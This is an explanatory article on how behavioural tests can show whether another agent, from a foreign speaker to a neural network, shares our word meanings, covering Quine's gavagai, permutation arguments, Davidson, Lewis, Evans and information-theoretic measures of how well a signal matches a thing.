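# Behavioural Tests of Whether Another Agent Shares Our Meanings, from Radical Translation to Neural Networks

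## What does it mean for two agents to share a meaning?

Behavioural tests of shared meaning are attempts to find out, from what an agent says and does, whether its words stand for the same things as ours. The agent can be a speaker of an unknown language, an infant, an animal or a computer program. People run such tests informally all the time. When somebody uses the usual words for objects and reacts sensibly to events, others assume that this person understands.

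Philosophers often start from an example in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), in which a linguist lives among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Suppose the man also reaches for his bow whenever a rabbit bolts. What has the linguist learned about the word?

Less than it seems. The man says "Gavagai" when rabbits are about, which fits "rabbit" but also fits "animal", "food" and "let's hunt". More listening won't separate "rabbit" from "animal", because the man makes one remark per scene. If he happens to say the word for "rabbit", the linguist never hears that he would have accepted the word for "animal" too. So the linguist has to ask. He says "Gavagai?" in front of a rabbit, a goat and an empty field, and notes whether the man agrees. (He has to guess which sounds mean yes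 and no as well. Quine suggests echoing the man's own remarks back to him and seeing which sound that usually brings.)

He also needs to know that the rabbit caused the answer. If the sentence meant that someone is away tracking a giraffe, the man might say yes all day, whether or not he saw a rabbit. To check, the linguist asks, gets a no, shows him the rabbit, asks again and gets a yes. Quine went on to argue that even complete evidence of this kind leaves several assignments of reference equally good, but the procedure rules out many wrong guesses.

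### Objects, events and other words

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. "Kyoto" refers to a particular city, and "rabbit", more loosely, to rabbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes competing accounts of how words get attached to things. In one family of theories, a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's own description. In another, a chain of speakers links the word back to an original act of naming, so people can refer to things they cannot identify. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that a person who has merely overheard the name "Feynman" can ask who Feynman is, and the question is about Feynman, even if that person could not pick the physicist out of a line-up. Failing a test of reference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least for names.

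Reference links a word to an object, and the obvious tests are to ask an agent to name an object ("What is this?") or choose one ("Which of these is the gavagai?"). Two agents can also share other links, such as one between a word and an event, and here an agent's actions count as evidence along with its words. Someone who calls out "Fire!" at the sight of flames and then strolls towards them has used the right word but reacted in the wrong way. To test this link, an experimenter stages the event, or a mismatch between event and word, and watches for a fitting reaction, such as flight or surprise. The stranger's reach for his bow is evidence of this kind. If he also says "Gavagai" and reaches for it when a deer bolts, the word may have more to do with hunting than with rabbits.

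Words also link to other words. Someone who accepts "this is a rabbit" should also accept "this is an animal", and should be able to say roughly what a rabbit is when there is no rabbit in sight. We can test this by asking about definitions, synonyms and which statements follow from others.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made a similar division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, using a word involves moves into language from perception, moves within language, and moves out of language into action. Sellars counted "It is raining, so the street will be wet" as a move within language that partly fixes what "raining" means, not merely as a fact about weather. On this view, an agent that always applied "rain" correctly but never drew this inference would only partly understand the word.

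A person can, to a surprising degree, have one link without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* summarises the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between referential competence (calling a horse "horse", saying whether there are spoons in the drawer) and inferential competence (knowing what follows from what). A zoologist may know far more about manatees than a layman who has lived among them, yet be worse at spotting one. The split is much starker after brain damage. In 1976, Heilman and colleagues described a stroke patient who could not do any task requiring word-to-word inference, yet named 23 of 25 common objects on sight. In many other patients, naming is impaired and inference is more or less intact. Kemmerer and colleagues studied 61 patients with language-related lesions and found 14 whose referential abilities had survived better than their inferential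 ones.

These cases show that it is risky to test one link and report on another, though they mostly concern naming from vision and so don't prove that reference and inference are separable in general. A chatbot that defines "rabbit" well has passed a test of word-to-word links, but that doesn't show it could find a rabbit.

### Is passing the test the same as understanding?

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% right on an exam. The other computes the distance from Newton's formula, d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Which one understands falling objects better?

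If understanding is nothing more than performing well, the program that uses the table understands better. If performance is only *evidence* of understanding, the program that uses the formula may understand better, because the formula captures how distance depends on time. Two scientists could agree on every score and still disagree about which program understands better. A new test would help, such as asking about a time that isn't in the table, because the first program would have nothing to return.

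So someone who holds the constitutive view can also prefer the formula, as long as the performance that matters includes new cases. The view comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. An old objection to it is that a large enough table could imitate a speaker without understanding anything. Moore (2022) takes a middle position in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, arguing that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding but may not be enough to attribute it, so researchers may have to look inside the system.

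The disagreement matters less for the design of experiments than one might expect. Even if sharing a word's meaning simply is applying the word alike in every situation, nobody can test every situation. The linguist sees a few dozen rabbits and infers how the word is used elsewhere, so the result is still evidence, in this case for a general pattern of behaviour. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers mostly treat their benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) the same way, as signs of an ability that extends beyond those questions. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), research on language technology has largely studied meaning by testing whether systems can do tasks that people believe require understanding.

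### How much a correct answer is worth

A result supports the claim that an agent understands only as far as the result would be less probable if the agent did not understand. Statisticians have an exact version. By the law of likelihood, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over H₂ when E is more probable under H₁, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio

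$$\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

How strongly a result supports one hypothesis over the other depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. A very improbable result can therefore be strong evidence if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than the other, while a result that is nearly certain under both provides almost no evidence because the ratio is close to one.

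In a simple choosing test, the experimenter says a word and the agent picks one of four objects, with the right object in a random place on each of ten trials. A guesser would get all ten right with probability (1/4)¹⁰, a little under one in a million. An agent that understands the words but slips now and then, say with 95% correct per trial, would do so with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A perfect score therefore favours understanding over guessing by roughly 628,000 to 1, but this ratio compares only those two explanations.

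An agent can also answer correctly without either understanding or guessing. It might follow the experimenter's glance to the right object, which works nine times in ten, or it might have seen the answer sheet.

| How the agent chooses | Probability of ten out of ten | Ratio in favour of understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understands the words (95% per trial) | 0.60 | |
| Guesses | 0.00000095 | about 628,000 |
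| Follows the experimenter's eyes (90% per trial) | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Has memorised the answers | 1 | 0.6 |

The same ten answers are strong evidence against guessing but only weak evidence against eye-following, and they slightly favour memorisation, since a memoriser would get a perfect score. Running a hundred trials instead of ten would not rule out memorisation. It would help to change the test so that the rival explanations predict a different result. If the experimenter wears a blindfold, the eye-follower's score drops back to one in four. If the objects and words are new, the memoriser's score also drops to one in four.

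The hypothesis that the agent understands is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify a rate of correct answers. The 95% above is an assumption. If the agent gets seven out of ten, the ratio against guessing is about 3 if understanding means 95% correct, and about 86 if it means 70%. The strictest users of the law, the likelihoodists, refuse to apply it to hypotheses this vague, and the classical school of statistics rejects the law altogether. A classical analysis would report only how improbable the score is for a guesser, which is fair to report but covers only one row of the table. The ratio also leaves out how plausible each explanation was beforehand, so a ratio of 1.7 will persuade almost nobody who started out sceptical.

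### Networks that produce words

Most of the machines that researchers now test this way are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The network's builders set these weights by training it rather than by hand. In the simplest kind of training, a procedure compares the network's output on an example with the output the builders want, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples.

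The examples can be labelled photographs. Chen and colleagues mention an image classifier that outputs "class 949" for a certain kind of picture. The pictures people had labelled with that number were of strawberries. Nothing about the number itself indicates a strawberry, and one could reasonably hold that people connected the two by labelling the pictures.

A language model's training examples are text, and the output it should produce is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The rabbit ran into its", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.5 to "burrow" and 0.01 to "car". Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty is 0.7 if that token was "burrow" and 4.6 if it was "car". To make a chatbot, developers then train the model further, for example by having people rate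 its answers and adjusting the weights to favour the kind of answers they prefer.

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. One common design divides each image into patches and converts them into the same form of numbers used for words, so that a single network can process both. The training examples include captioned pictures, from which the model can learn to connect the word "rabbit" with how a rabbit looks. A model trained on text alone lacks this connection, although the vision-language model still encounters rabbits only in pictures.

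The behaviour of such a system includes its answers. It also includes the probabilities it gives to words, because these are the network's output and the visible text is drawn from them. The weights and the numbers passing between units are internal, so a behavioural test does not examine them.

A model's word probabilities can show preferences that a single answer would hide, much as reaction times do in people. In Moore's example, people who associate earlier times with the left respond faster when the layout of a task matches that association. A model with a similar bias should give the correct answer a higher probability in the matching layout, even if it gets both layouts right. These probabilities can mislead, though, because they apply to words rather than meanings. The probability that "rabbit" comes next can be low simply because some of the probability goes to "bunny".

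### Why a machine is harder than a foreigner

The linguist had an enormous advantage because the stranger has eyes like his, gets hungry, and grew up among animals and people. This let him assume that whatever sights would prompt him to agree to "Rabbit" would prompt the stranger to agree to "Gavagai". Moore points out that people also assume in everyday talk that others represent things much as they do, and until recently they had never talked with anything that violated this assumption. We have no grounds for assuming that a chatbot has, for example, the human urge to coo over babies.

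Much of the evidence we use to interpret a stranger's words carries less weight for a language model. The stranger reaches for his bow because he wants to eat. A language model doesn't get hungry, so if it writes that it would reach for a bow, the sentence most likely comes from other sentences about hunters. Unlike the stranger, a text-only model has never handled rabbits and is connected to them only through what people have written. Some philosophers think this indirect connection is enough for its words to refer. Others think reference requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

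GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. In a law graduate, that score is good evidence of legal understanding because people who earn it tend to have other things too, such as experience and the ability to handle cases unlike any seen before. Chen and colleagues warn that a machine may lack these, in which case we cannot infer understanding from its score, even though the score is real.

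The training text of a language model includes published psychological tests and descriptions of how people respond to them, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out. The paper treats extrapolation from this text as the most critical alternative explanation of a model's score, and asks researchers to rule out each alternative with a separate indicator. This is a more troublesome form of the case in the bottom row of the table, because the model does not need to have stored the exact question. It may be able to produce the expected answer after training on enough text about how people answer questions of that type.

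Researchers respond by altering the tests. If a familiar puzzle has an object hidden in a cupboard, they make the cupboard doors transparent, which changes what a character can see and should change the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) grants that such changes narrow down the explanations but still classes the evidence as indirect. It finds that behavioural evidence dominates for every ability it reviews, partly because looking inside a model requires access to its weights, which outsiders seldom have for the largest models. A model is in one respect easier to test than a person, because an experimenter can put the same question to it a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one word at a time, and it will not remember earlier attempts or get bored.

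## Can behaviour ever settle what a word refers to?

Quine thought that behaviour settles a good deal about whole sentences and much less about single words. He argued from the case of radical translation, in which a linguist translates a language without the help of a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in one scene after another and notes the answers, to collect what Quine called the sentence's "stimulus meaning".

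### What yes and no can establish

The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence is the set of stimulations that would prompt a particular speaker, at a particular time, to agree to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the set that would prompt him to disagree, and the full stimulus meaning is the pair. Quine meant "prompt" causally, so the stimulation has to turn a no into a yes, as in the linguist's earlier check.

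Quine used "stimulation" to mean the pattern of light that reaches the eyes over a few moments (and, in the full version, whatever reaches the other senses), not the rabbit itself. A good stuffed rabbit prompts the same yes as a live one, and a live one in bad light may prompt no answer. The set also includes patterns that nobody will ever see, because stimulus meaning is a disposition, like the solubility of a sugar lump that never touches water. The linguist estimates stimulus meaning from samples.

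Whether "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "There's a rabbit" is then an ordinary factual question, and the linguist can correct a wrong answer by sampling more. Stimulus meaning works less well for sentences that depend on background knowledge. Two English speakers looking at the same face may disagree about "Bachelor?" because only one of them heard about the wedding. Even "Gavagai" depends slightly on background knowledge, since the locals might know of a fly that lives only around rabbits and say yes when they see only the fly. So the linguist starts with what Quine called observation sentences, such as "It's raining", on which nearly everyone who knows the language gives the same verdict in the same scene.

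The linguist can also identify some logical words by questioning the man. If adding a certain sound turns every short sentence the man accepts into one he rejects, and the other way round, the sound means "not". If a sound joins two sentences into one that he accepts exactly when he accepts both, it means "and". Even without translating them, the linguist can find sentences that the man accepts no matter what he sees, and pairs of sentences that he treats alike. According to Quine, direct questioning can go no further.

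### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Even a perfect match between "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" wouldn't show that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might refer to undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet still attached to the animal, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so the man would say yes and no in the same scenes whichever of the three he meant.

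Pointing doesn't show whether a word refers to a rabbit, a part of the rabbit or its present stage, because a finger aimed at the rabbit is aimed at all three. Moving the finger to the ear doesn't help, because the ear is still part of the rabbit.

Questions about sameness and number look more promising. If gavagais are rabbits, the man should answer yes to "Is this the same gavagai as the one this morning?" If they are rabbit stages, he should answer no, since the morning's stage is over. But the linguist has to ask this in the man's language, so he needs a translation for "is the same as". Suppose he has noticed a word, "blit", that seems to mean this, and asks "Gavagai blit gavagai?" while pointing twice.

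| Where he points | The man's answer | "gavagai" = rabbit, "blit" = is the same as | "gavagai" = rabbit stage, "blit" = is a stage of the same animal as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rabbit, morning and noon | Yes | It is one rabbit | The two stages belong to one animal |
| Two different rabbits | No | They are different rabbits | The stages belong to different animals |

Both translations fit both answers. The linguist has the same freedom in translating "another", plural endings and number words. Quine argued that the linguist chooses translations for "gavagai" and all these expressions together, and a change in one can compensate for a change in another. He called such choices "analytical hypotheses", and they include deciding where one word ends and the next begins.

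Working linguists settle the question by assuming that a short word refers to a conspicuous whole thing, so they translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" and expect a longer phrase for "rabbit part". Quine accepted this as a working rule but denied that it was a discovery about the speaker. He was also not persuaded that someone raised in both languages would know the right translation. He replied that a second bilingual could pair up the sentences differently and still speak each language exactly as the first does.

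*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Quine was claiming there is no fact about what a word refers to, not just that the fact is hard to find. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the facts relevant to meaning are facts about how people are disposed to behave. Quine based this premise on physicalism. He held that if there are facts about a subject, physical facts must fix them, and that the physical facts relevant to translation are dispositions to speak. Someone who rejects the premise about behaviour can accept everything in the table and still believe that "gavagai" refers only to rabbits.

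The thesis does not depend on the story about the linguist. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, states it as the claim that every language has indefinitely many fundamentally different interpretations that are equally correct. Logic alone provides a large family of candidate interpretations.

### Swapping the animals

Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages are all in the same place, but the permutation argument gives a word a referent somewhere else. A permutation is a rule that matches each thing in a collection with a thing in the same collection, using each thing as a match exactly once.

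Suppose a world contains three animals. Ann and Bob are rabbits, and Cleo is a fox who chases Ann but not Bob. The permutation sends Ann to Bob, Bob to Cleo, and Cleo to Ann. We can use it to reinterpret every name and predicate. If a name usually refers to one animal, it now refers to the animal that the permutation sends that one to. If a predicate usually applies to certain animals, it now applies to the animals that the permutation sends those to.

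| Word | Usual reference | Swapped reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ann" | Ann | Bob |
| "Bob" | Bob | Cleo |
| "Cleo" | Cleo | Ann |
| "rabbit" | Ann, Bob | Bob, Cleo |
| "fox" | Cleo | Ann |
| "chases" | Cleo → Ann | Ann → Bob |

"Ann is a rabbit" is true on the usual reading. It is also true on the swapped reading, where "Ann" refers to Bob and "rabbit" applies to Bob and Cleo. "Cleo is a rabbit" is false on the usual reading and stays false on the swapped one, because "Cleo" now refers to Ann and the swapped "rabbit" doesn't apply to her. "Cleo chases Ann" stays true, because the names now refer to Ann and Bob, the pair that the swapped "chases" covers. "Cleo chases every rabbit" is false on the usual reading because Cleo doesn't chase Bob. It stays false on the swapped reading because the swapped "chases" links Ann to Bob but not to Cleo.

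This works for every sentence. Write $I$ for the usual interpretation, $p$ for the permutation and $I'$ for the swapped interpretation, so that $I'(a) = p(I(a))$ for a name $a$, and $I'(F)$ is the set of all $p(x)$ with $x$ in $I(F)$ for a predicate $F$. Because $p$ never sends two animals to the same one,

$$I(a) \in I(F) \iff I'(a) \in I'(F)$$

The left side gives the condition for "a is F" to be true on the usual reading, and the right side gives the condition on the swapped reading. The same argument applies to relations like "chases", with pairs in place of single animals. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so those sentences keep their truth values too. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep theirs, because these words range over the whole collection and the permutation maps exactly one member to each member.

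Changing the situation does not reveal the swap. Suppose Ann falls ill, so that "Ann is ill" becomes true on the usual reading. On the swapped reading, "Ann" refers to Bob, and "ill" applies to any animal to which the rule sends an ill one. The rule sends Ann to Bob, so the sentence becomes true on this reading at the same moment, even though Bob is healthy. Pointing at Ann and saying "this" also fails to reveal the swap, because on the swapped reading "this" can refer to Bob when someone points at Ann. Commands don't reveal it either. The man obeys "Fetch Ann" by bringing Ann, and on the swapped reading bringing Ann counts as "fetching" Bob.

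With a bigger collection, the same trick leaves it unsettled whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney, an example from Williams's *The Inscrutability of Reference* (2005). Williams thinks the argument applies to fewer accounts of reference than its supporters suppose. It threatens accounts on which the best overall theory of a language fixes what its words refer to, where "best" depends mostly on getting whole sentences right. The argument fails if a sentence instead expresses a structure that has the animals themselves among its parts, because "Ann is a rabbit" would then express something containing Ann on one reading and something containing Bob on the other.

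### Davidson: charity and triangulation

In 1973 Donald Davidson, who had been Quine's student, gave the linguist a different task. His radical interpreter builds a theory rather than a dictionary. The theory gives the conditions under which each sentence of the speaker's language is true. For example, "Gavagai", said by this man now, is true if and only if there is a rabbit near him now. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.

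A speaker holds a sentence true because of what it means and because of what he believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. If the speaker says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "hawk" and he might believe that every rabbit has an invisible hawk above it. Further observation can't refute this interpretation, because the interpreter can always attribute another odd belief to him.

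Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists these as two principles, coherence and correspondence. The man may still be wrong now and then, say about a brown stone at dusk. But an interpretation that makes him wrong about nearly everything is a bad one, and in Davidson's view it would leave no grounds for saying what his beliefs are about. Quine had used a more limited version for logic. If a translation has people readily accepting "p and not p", he would sooner conclude that the translation is wrong.

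Charity rules out the invisible hawks but doesn't answer the permutation argument. The swapped reading makes exactly the same sentences true as the usual one, so the speaker is right equally often on both readings, and an interpreter can't use charity to choose between them.

In later work Davidson added triangulation. When a rabbit prompts a speaker to say "Gavagai", the chain of causes runs from sunlight to the rabbit, the light it reflects, the image on the retina and the signal in the nerve. Davidson argued that if the speaker were alone, nothing would determine which link the word is about. If a second person sees the rabbit too, each can notice and respond to the other's reaction. Their retinas and nerves are separate, so the two chains meet at the rabbit. On Davidson's view, this common cause, together with their responses to each other, gives the word its subject matter.

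This improves on Quine in one respect. Quine's stimulations happen at the surface of each person's body, so two people can't share them, but both can respond to the same rabbit. Triangulation does assume that the two people already group things alike. It also picks out a place better than it picks out a thing, since the causal chains that cross at the rabbit also cross at the rabbit's present stage and at the fur on its near side. Davidson didn't claim to have made reference determinate. He compared the rival schemes to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures without conflict. The comparison seems fair for the swapped animals, where the changes cancel out and no sentence about the world changes in truth value, but it doesn't settle whether "Ann" refers to Ann.

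### Lewis: all the physical facts

David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a version of the problem that gives the interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including facts about his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with Davidson's version, in which the interpreter has only behaviour to go on. Chalmers adds that the behaviour-only programmes have gradually lost favour, and sketches a third version for AI, in which the evidence is the computation that a system carries out.

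The extra evidence matters, because looking inside could distinguish someone who grasps a rule from someone who has memorised the answers. The interpreter also has constraints on how to infer beliefs and meanings from physical facts. Karl should mostly believe what we would have believed in his place, and his beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Lewis was confident that these constraints would leave little room for choice. He said that if someone showed him two perfect solutions that disagreed, he would conclude only that he had not yet found all the constraints. Quine would surely have called that faith. Lewis assumes that there is an answer and lets that guide the search for constraints, whereas Quine accepts only the constraints that the evidence supplies and reports what they leave open.

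Physical facts also suggest an objection to the swapped reading. Ann was there when people gave her the name and Bob was not, so that history seems to tie the name to Ann. Hilary Putnam, who used permutations to attack the idea that words have fixed referents in a world independent of minds, replied that "The name's history leads back to Ann" is one more sentence, and a permutation can reinterpret "history" and "leads back to" along with everything else. Lewis thought this missed the point, because the proposal is that the actual history fixes the reference, and reinterpreting the word "history" doesn't change what happened.

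Lewis seems right about this, at least for names. But the causal history of Ann's name leads back equally to Ann, to a stage of Ann, and to the parts of Ann that faced the people naming her. Causal facts can therefore rule out the swapped animals and still leave Quine's original three candidates.

When two interpretations make the speaker equally right, Lewis's better-known constraint favours the one that assigns more natural properties to the speaker's words. He held that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Being a rabbit is a fairly natural property, unlike being Bob or Cleo, which is the property the swapped interpretation assigns to "rabbit".

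This breaks the tie, provided that some properties are objectively more natural than others and that this affects what people mean even when they know nothing about it. Quine could answer that a preference for natural properties is just another rule of thumb for linguists, like the rule about short words and whole animals, and that it is being treated as a law. The ranking also helps less with the older rivals, since a rabbit stage is hardly gerrymandered. Williams, who objects to Lewis's proposal, considers a rival interpretation on which all the words refer to numbers. If the perfectly natural properties are those of physics, a definition of "rabbit" in terms of particles would be enormously long, and it isn't obvious that it would rank above a compact definition of some set of numbers.

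### Evans: brown rabbits with white tails

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, looked at what happens when predicates combine. Suppose the linguist has found a word for "white" and asks "White gavagai?" about a brown rabbit with a white tail. The man says no. If "gavagai" referred to undetached rabbit parts, he should have said yes, because the tail is a white undetached rabbit part.

Someone who thinks "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts can say that the man's word for "white" means "part of a white animal". That would explain why he doesn't use the two words together for a white tail on a rabbit that isn't white. But he also uses the word for white huts and for white feathers on the ground, so it would have to mean "part of a white animal" next to "gavagai" and something else next to "hut". A single rule such as "part of something white" fails, because the tail is white and counts as a part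 of itself. Each repair that works has to mention the boundary of the whole rabbit. Evans argued that if this boundary explains how the man uses the combination, we should say that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits.

Evans assumes that a theory of meaning should explain how a speaker who learned "white" and "gavagai" separately gets "white gavagai" right the first time he hears it. By that standard, a theory with one meaning for "white" is better than a theory that needs a new one for every noun. Quine could grant that it is the better manual and still deny that it is the true one. But scientists usually treat the simpler explanation of somebody's abilities as more likely to be true, and Quine, who saw philosophy as continuous with science, needed to explain why this case is different. His answer was that a choice between manuals, unlike a theory in physics, has nothing to be right or wrong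 about, which is close to assuming his conclusion.

The argument has less force against rabbit stages. A stage of a white rabbit is white all over, so colours cause no trouble. Tense is harder, because a momentary stage was not brown last winter, but the defender can translate "was brown" as "has an earlier stage that is brown". Some metaphysicians believe that ordinary words refer to stages, and they have worked out translations of this kind for their own purposes. A rabbit that sits in the garden all day has a vast number of stages, so "one gavagai today" has to count stages of the same animal as one. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) discusses Quine's claim that dividing reference over rabbits, slices or parts makes little difference to which sentences are true. The claim holds up better for slices than for parts.

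### Werning: how much the whole fixes about the parts

Werning, in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, accepts Quine's starting point and tries to get more out of it. Observation sentences have their stimulus meanings. Werning adds three principles about language, all from Frege and Husserl:

- The meanings of an expression's parts determine its meaning, given how they fit together.
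- Two words have the same meaning exactly when replacing one by the other never changes the meaning of a larger expression.
- Words with the same meaning fit into the same slots, so that replacing one by the other never turns sense into nonsense.

By a theorem of the logician Wilfrid Hodges, given these principles and the meanings of the observation sentences, there is exactly one way to assign meanings to all the words in those sentences, up to isomorphism. So "gavagai" and another word mean the same exactly when swapping them never changes the meaning of an observation sentence. Werning's assumptions therefore rule out Quine's suggestion that linguists are free to settle such matters in conflicting ways.

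The qualification "up to isomorphism" weakens the result considerably, however. Two assignments of meaning count as the same if they agree on which words share a meaning and which differ, even if they disagree on what the meanings are. In the world of three animals, "Ann" and "Bob" have different referents on both the usual reading and the swapped one, so the theorem doesn't rule out the swap. Werning acknowledges that his argument doesn't remove the indeterminacy of reference. He builds meanings from states of the senses, and he points out that these couldn't fix reference anyway, since a perfect imitation of a rabbit produces the same states as a rabbit. He would rather give up the old principle that meaning determines reference.

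Quine could therefore concede most of this. He might also ask for evidence that languages obey the rule about slots. English speakers say "Alex is likely to leave" but not "Alex is probable to leave", so by that rule "likely" and "probable" differ in meaning, which not every linguist believes. The result also covers only the vocabulary of observation sentences, which leaves out belief reports such as "John believes that it's cold in here". Still, test designers may be able to use an agent's reactions to whole sentences to work out which of its words have the same meaning.

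### Wentworth and Lorell: one cow is enough

A small child hears "cow" once or twice, points at a different cow and says "cow?", and is right. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, conclude from such cases that the child isn't choosing among all the things the word could stand for, because one or two examples would be far too few. Their conclusion bears on Quine's problem, although they don't frame it as a reply to him.

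Suppose the child's view of a scene amounts to a million bits, that is, a million yes-or-no facts. A possible meaning for "cow" is then any way of sorting all possible scenes into yes and no, and there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ of those. To single one out, the child would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits of information, a number with about 300,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the visible universe has about 80. A yes or no from a parent gives at most one bit, and ten answers can separate at most 1,024 candidates, so a child who learns "cow" from ten answers must have started with a very short list of possible meanings.

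Wentworth and Lorell's explanation is that learning happens in two stages. The child first finds clusters in what it sees, without using words, and then only has to attach a word to an existing cluster. Since Alice and Bob also understand each other, the clusters in Alice's head must correspond to those in Bob's, and Wentworth and Lorell ask what sort of cluster would guarantee this. Their first condition is that once you know which cluster a thing belongs to, knowing some of its features should not help you predict the others. The second is that you should still be able to work out the cluster after ignoring any single feature. If both agents' clusters meet these conditions and the agents make the same predictions, then each agent's label can be worked out from the other's, at least approximately.

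They tried this on a standard set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers, running the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Each run's label carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing the label from one run left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other. That is good agreement, but two copies of one program given the same four measurements are about the easiest case. They also sketch a richer version for teacups and other rigid objects, in which nouns attach to clusters of shapes and verbs to clusters of movements, and they admit that it has large gaps.

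The list doesn't have to be short, a small correction that Wentworth largely accepted when a reader raised it. It could be immense, as long as the child and the adult both expect the same few items on it to come up. Two people who agree to meet on "the moon" don't need to rule out every other moon in the galaxy.

Quine could accept even that. He never denied that people find the same things similar, and he thought experiments could measure this in both people and animals. He objected that similarity doesn't decide what counts as one thing. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions don't decide this either, because they compare the information that two labels carry. "There is a rabbit here" and "there is an undetached rabbit part here" are true in the same scenes. Each can be inferred with certainty from the other, so by this standard they are the same concept.

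The argument does give Quine's linguist a reason to expect agreement about new cases. Before he has tested "gavagai" on a white rabbit, a dead one or a hare, countless rules for using the word fit his notes, and most of them would fail on the next animal. If he and the speaker share a short list of concepts, nearly all of those rules become improbable. An AI system may share less of that list, and Wentworth gives substantial probability to such systems using many concepts that translate badly into ours. In that case, the rules to worry about are those that fit the cases seen so far but fail on new ones. Stuart Armstrong addresses these in his answer to Quine by asking how well a signal matches a thing over a stated set of environments, meaning the situations in which someone checks one against the other.

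## How can the match between a signal and a thing be measured?

Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, set out his test in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. He defines a variable X inside an agent as a symbol for a feature x of the world, over a set of environments E, if someone who knows X can predict x well in those environments. X can be the current in a wire or the firing of some neurons. In a behavioural test, X is the word the agent says.

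Armstrong included the set of environments, E, in the definition because people who disagree about whether a machine understands a word tend to be considering different environments. One side points to cases in which the machine gets "cat" right. The other side finds a cat that it gets wrong and concludes that it never understood the word. Both observations can be correct, so a claim that X stands for x is incomplete until it specifies E.

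### Cats, dogs and bits

For "predict well", Armstrong suggests high mutual information or low conditional entropy, two measures from information theory. The entropy of x is the uncertainty about x before anyone looks at the signal, where $a$ runs over the values that x can take:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{a} P(x=a)\,\log_2 P(x=a)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows the signal:

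$$H(x \mid X) = -\sum_{s,a} P(X=s,\;x=a)\,\log_2 P(x=a \mid X=s)$$

The mutual information is the difference between the two, or the number of bits by which the signal reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(X;x) = H(x) - H(x \mid X)$$

Armstrong's example is a network whose training pictures show only black cats and white dogs. Suppose there are 50 of each, and the network responds only to colour, with the output "dark" or "light". Before seeing the output, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty, because a cat and a dog are equally likely. The output removes that uncertainty, since every "dark" picture shows a cat and every "light" one shows a dog. It therefore carries 1 bit about "cat", and also 1 bit about "black". Armstrong says that within this set it makes no sense to ask which of the two the output stands for, because there are no white cats or black dogs to tell them apart.

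With 25 each of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs, the odds of a cat are still even after the output "dark". The output therefore carries 0 bits about "cat" but still carries 1 bit about "black".

| Pictures | Information about "black" | Information about "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 black cats, 50 white dogs | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 45 black cats, 5 white cats, 5 black dogs, 45 white dogs | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
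| 25 of each combination | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the middle row, someone who reads "dark" as "cat" is right about 90 animals in 100. This makes the network look like a decent cat detector, although it has nothing to do with cats.

When a thing is rare, a signal can have a high percentage of correct answers without being informative. If one scene in a hundred contains a rabbit, a man who never says "gavagai" is right 99% of the time, but his silence carries 0 bits of information about rabbits. Even a perfect signal could carry only 0.08 bits, because that is the entropy of whether a rabbit is present. It therefore helps to report the share of this entropy that a signal removes.

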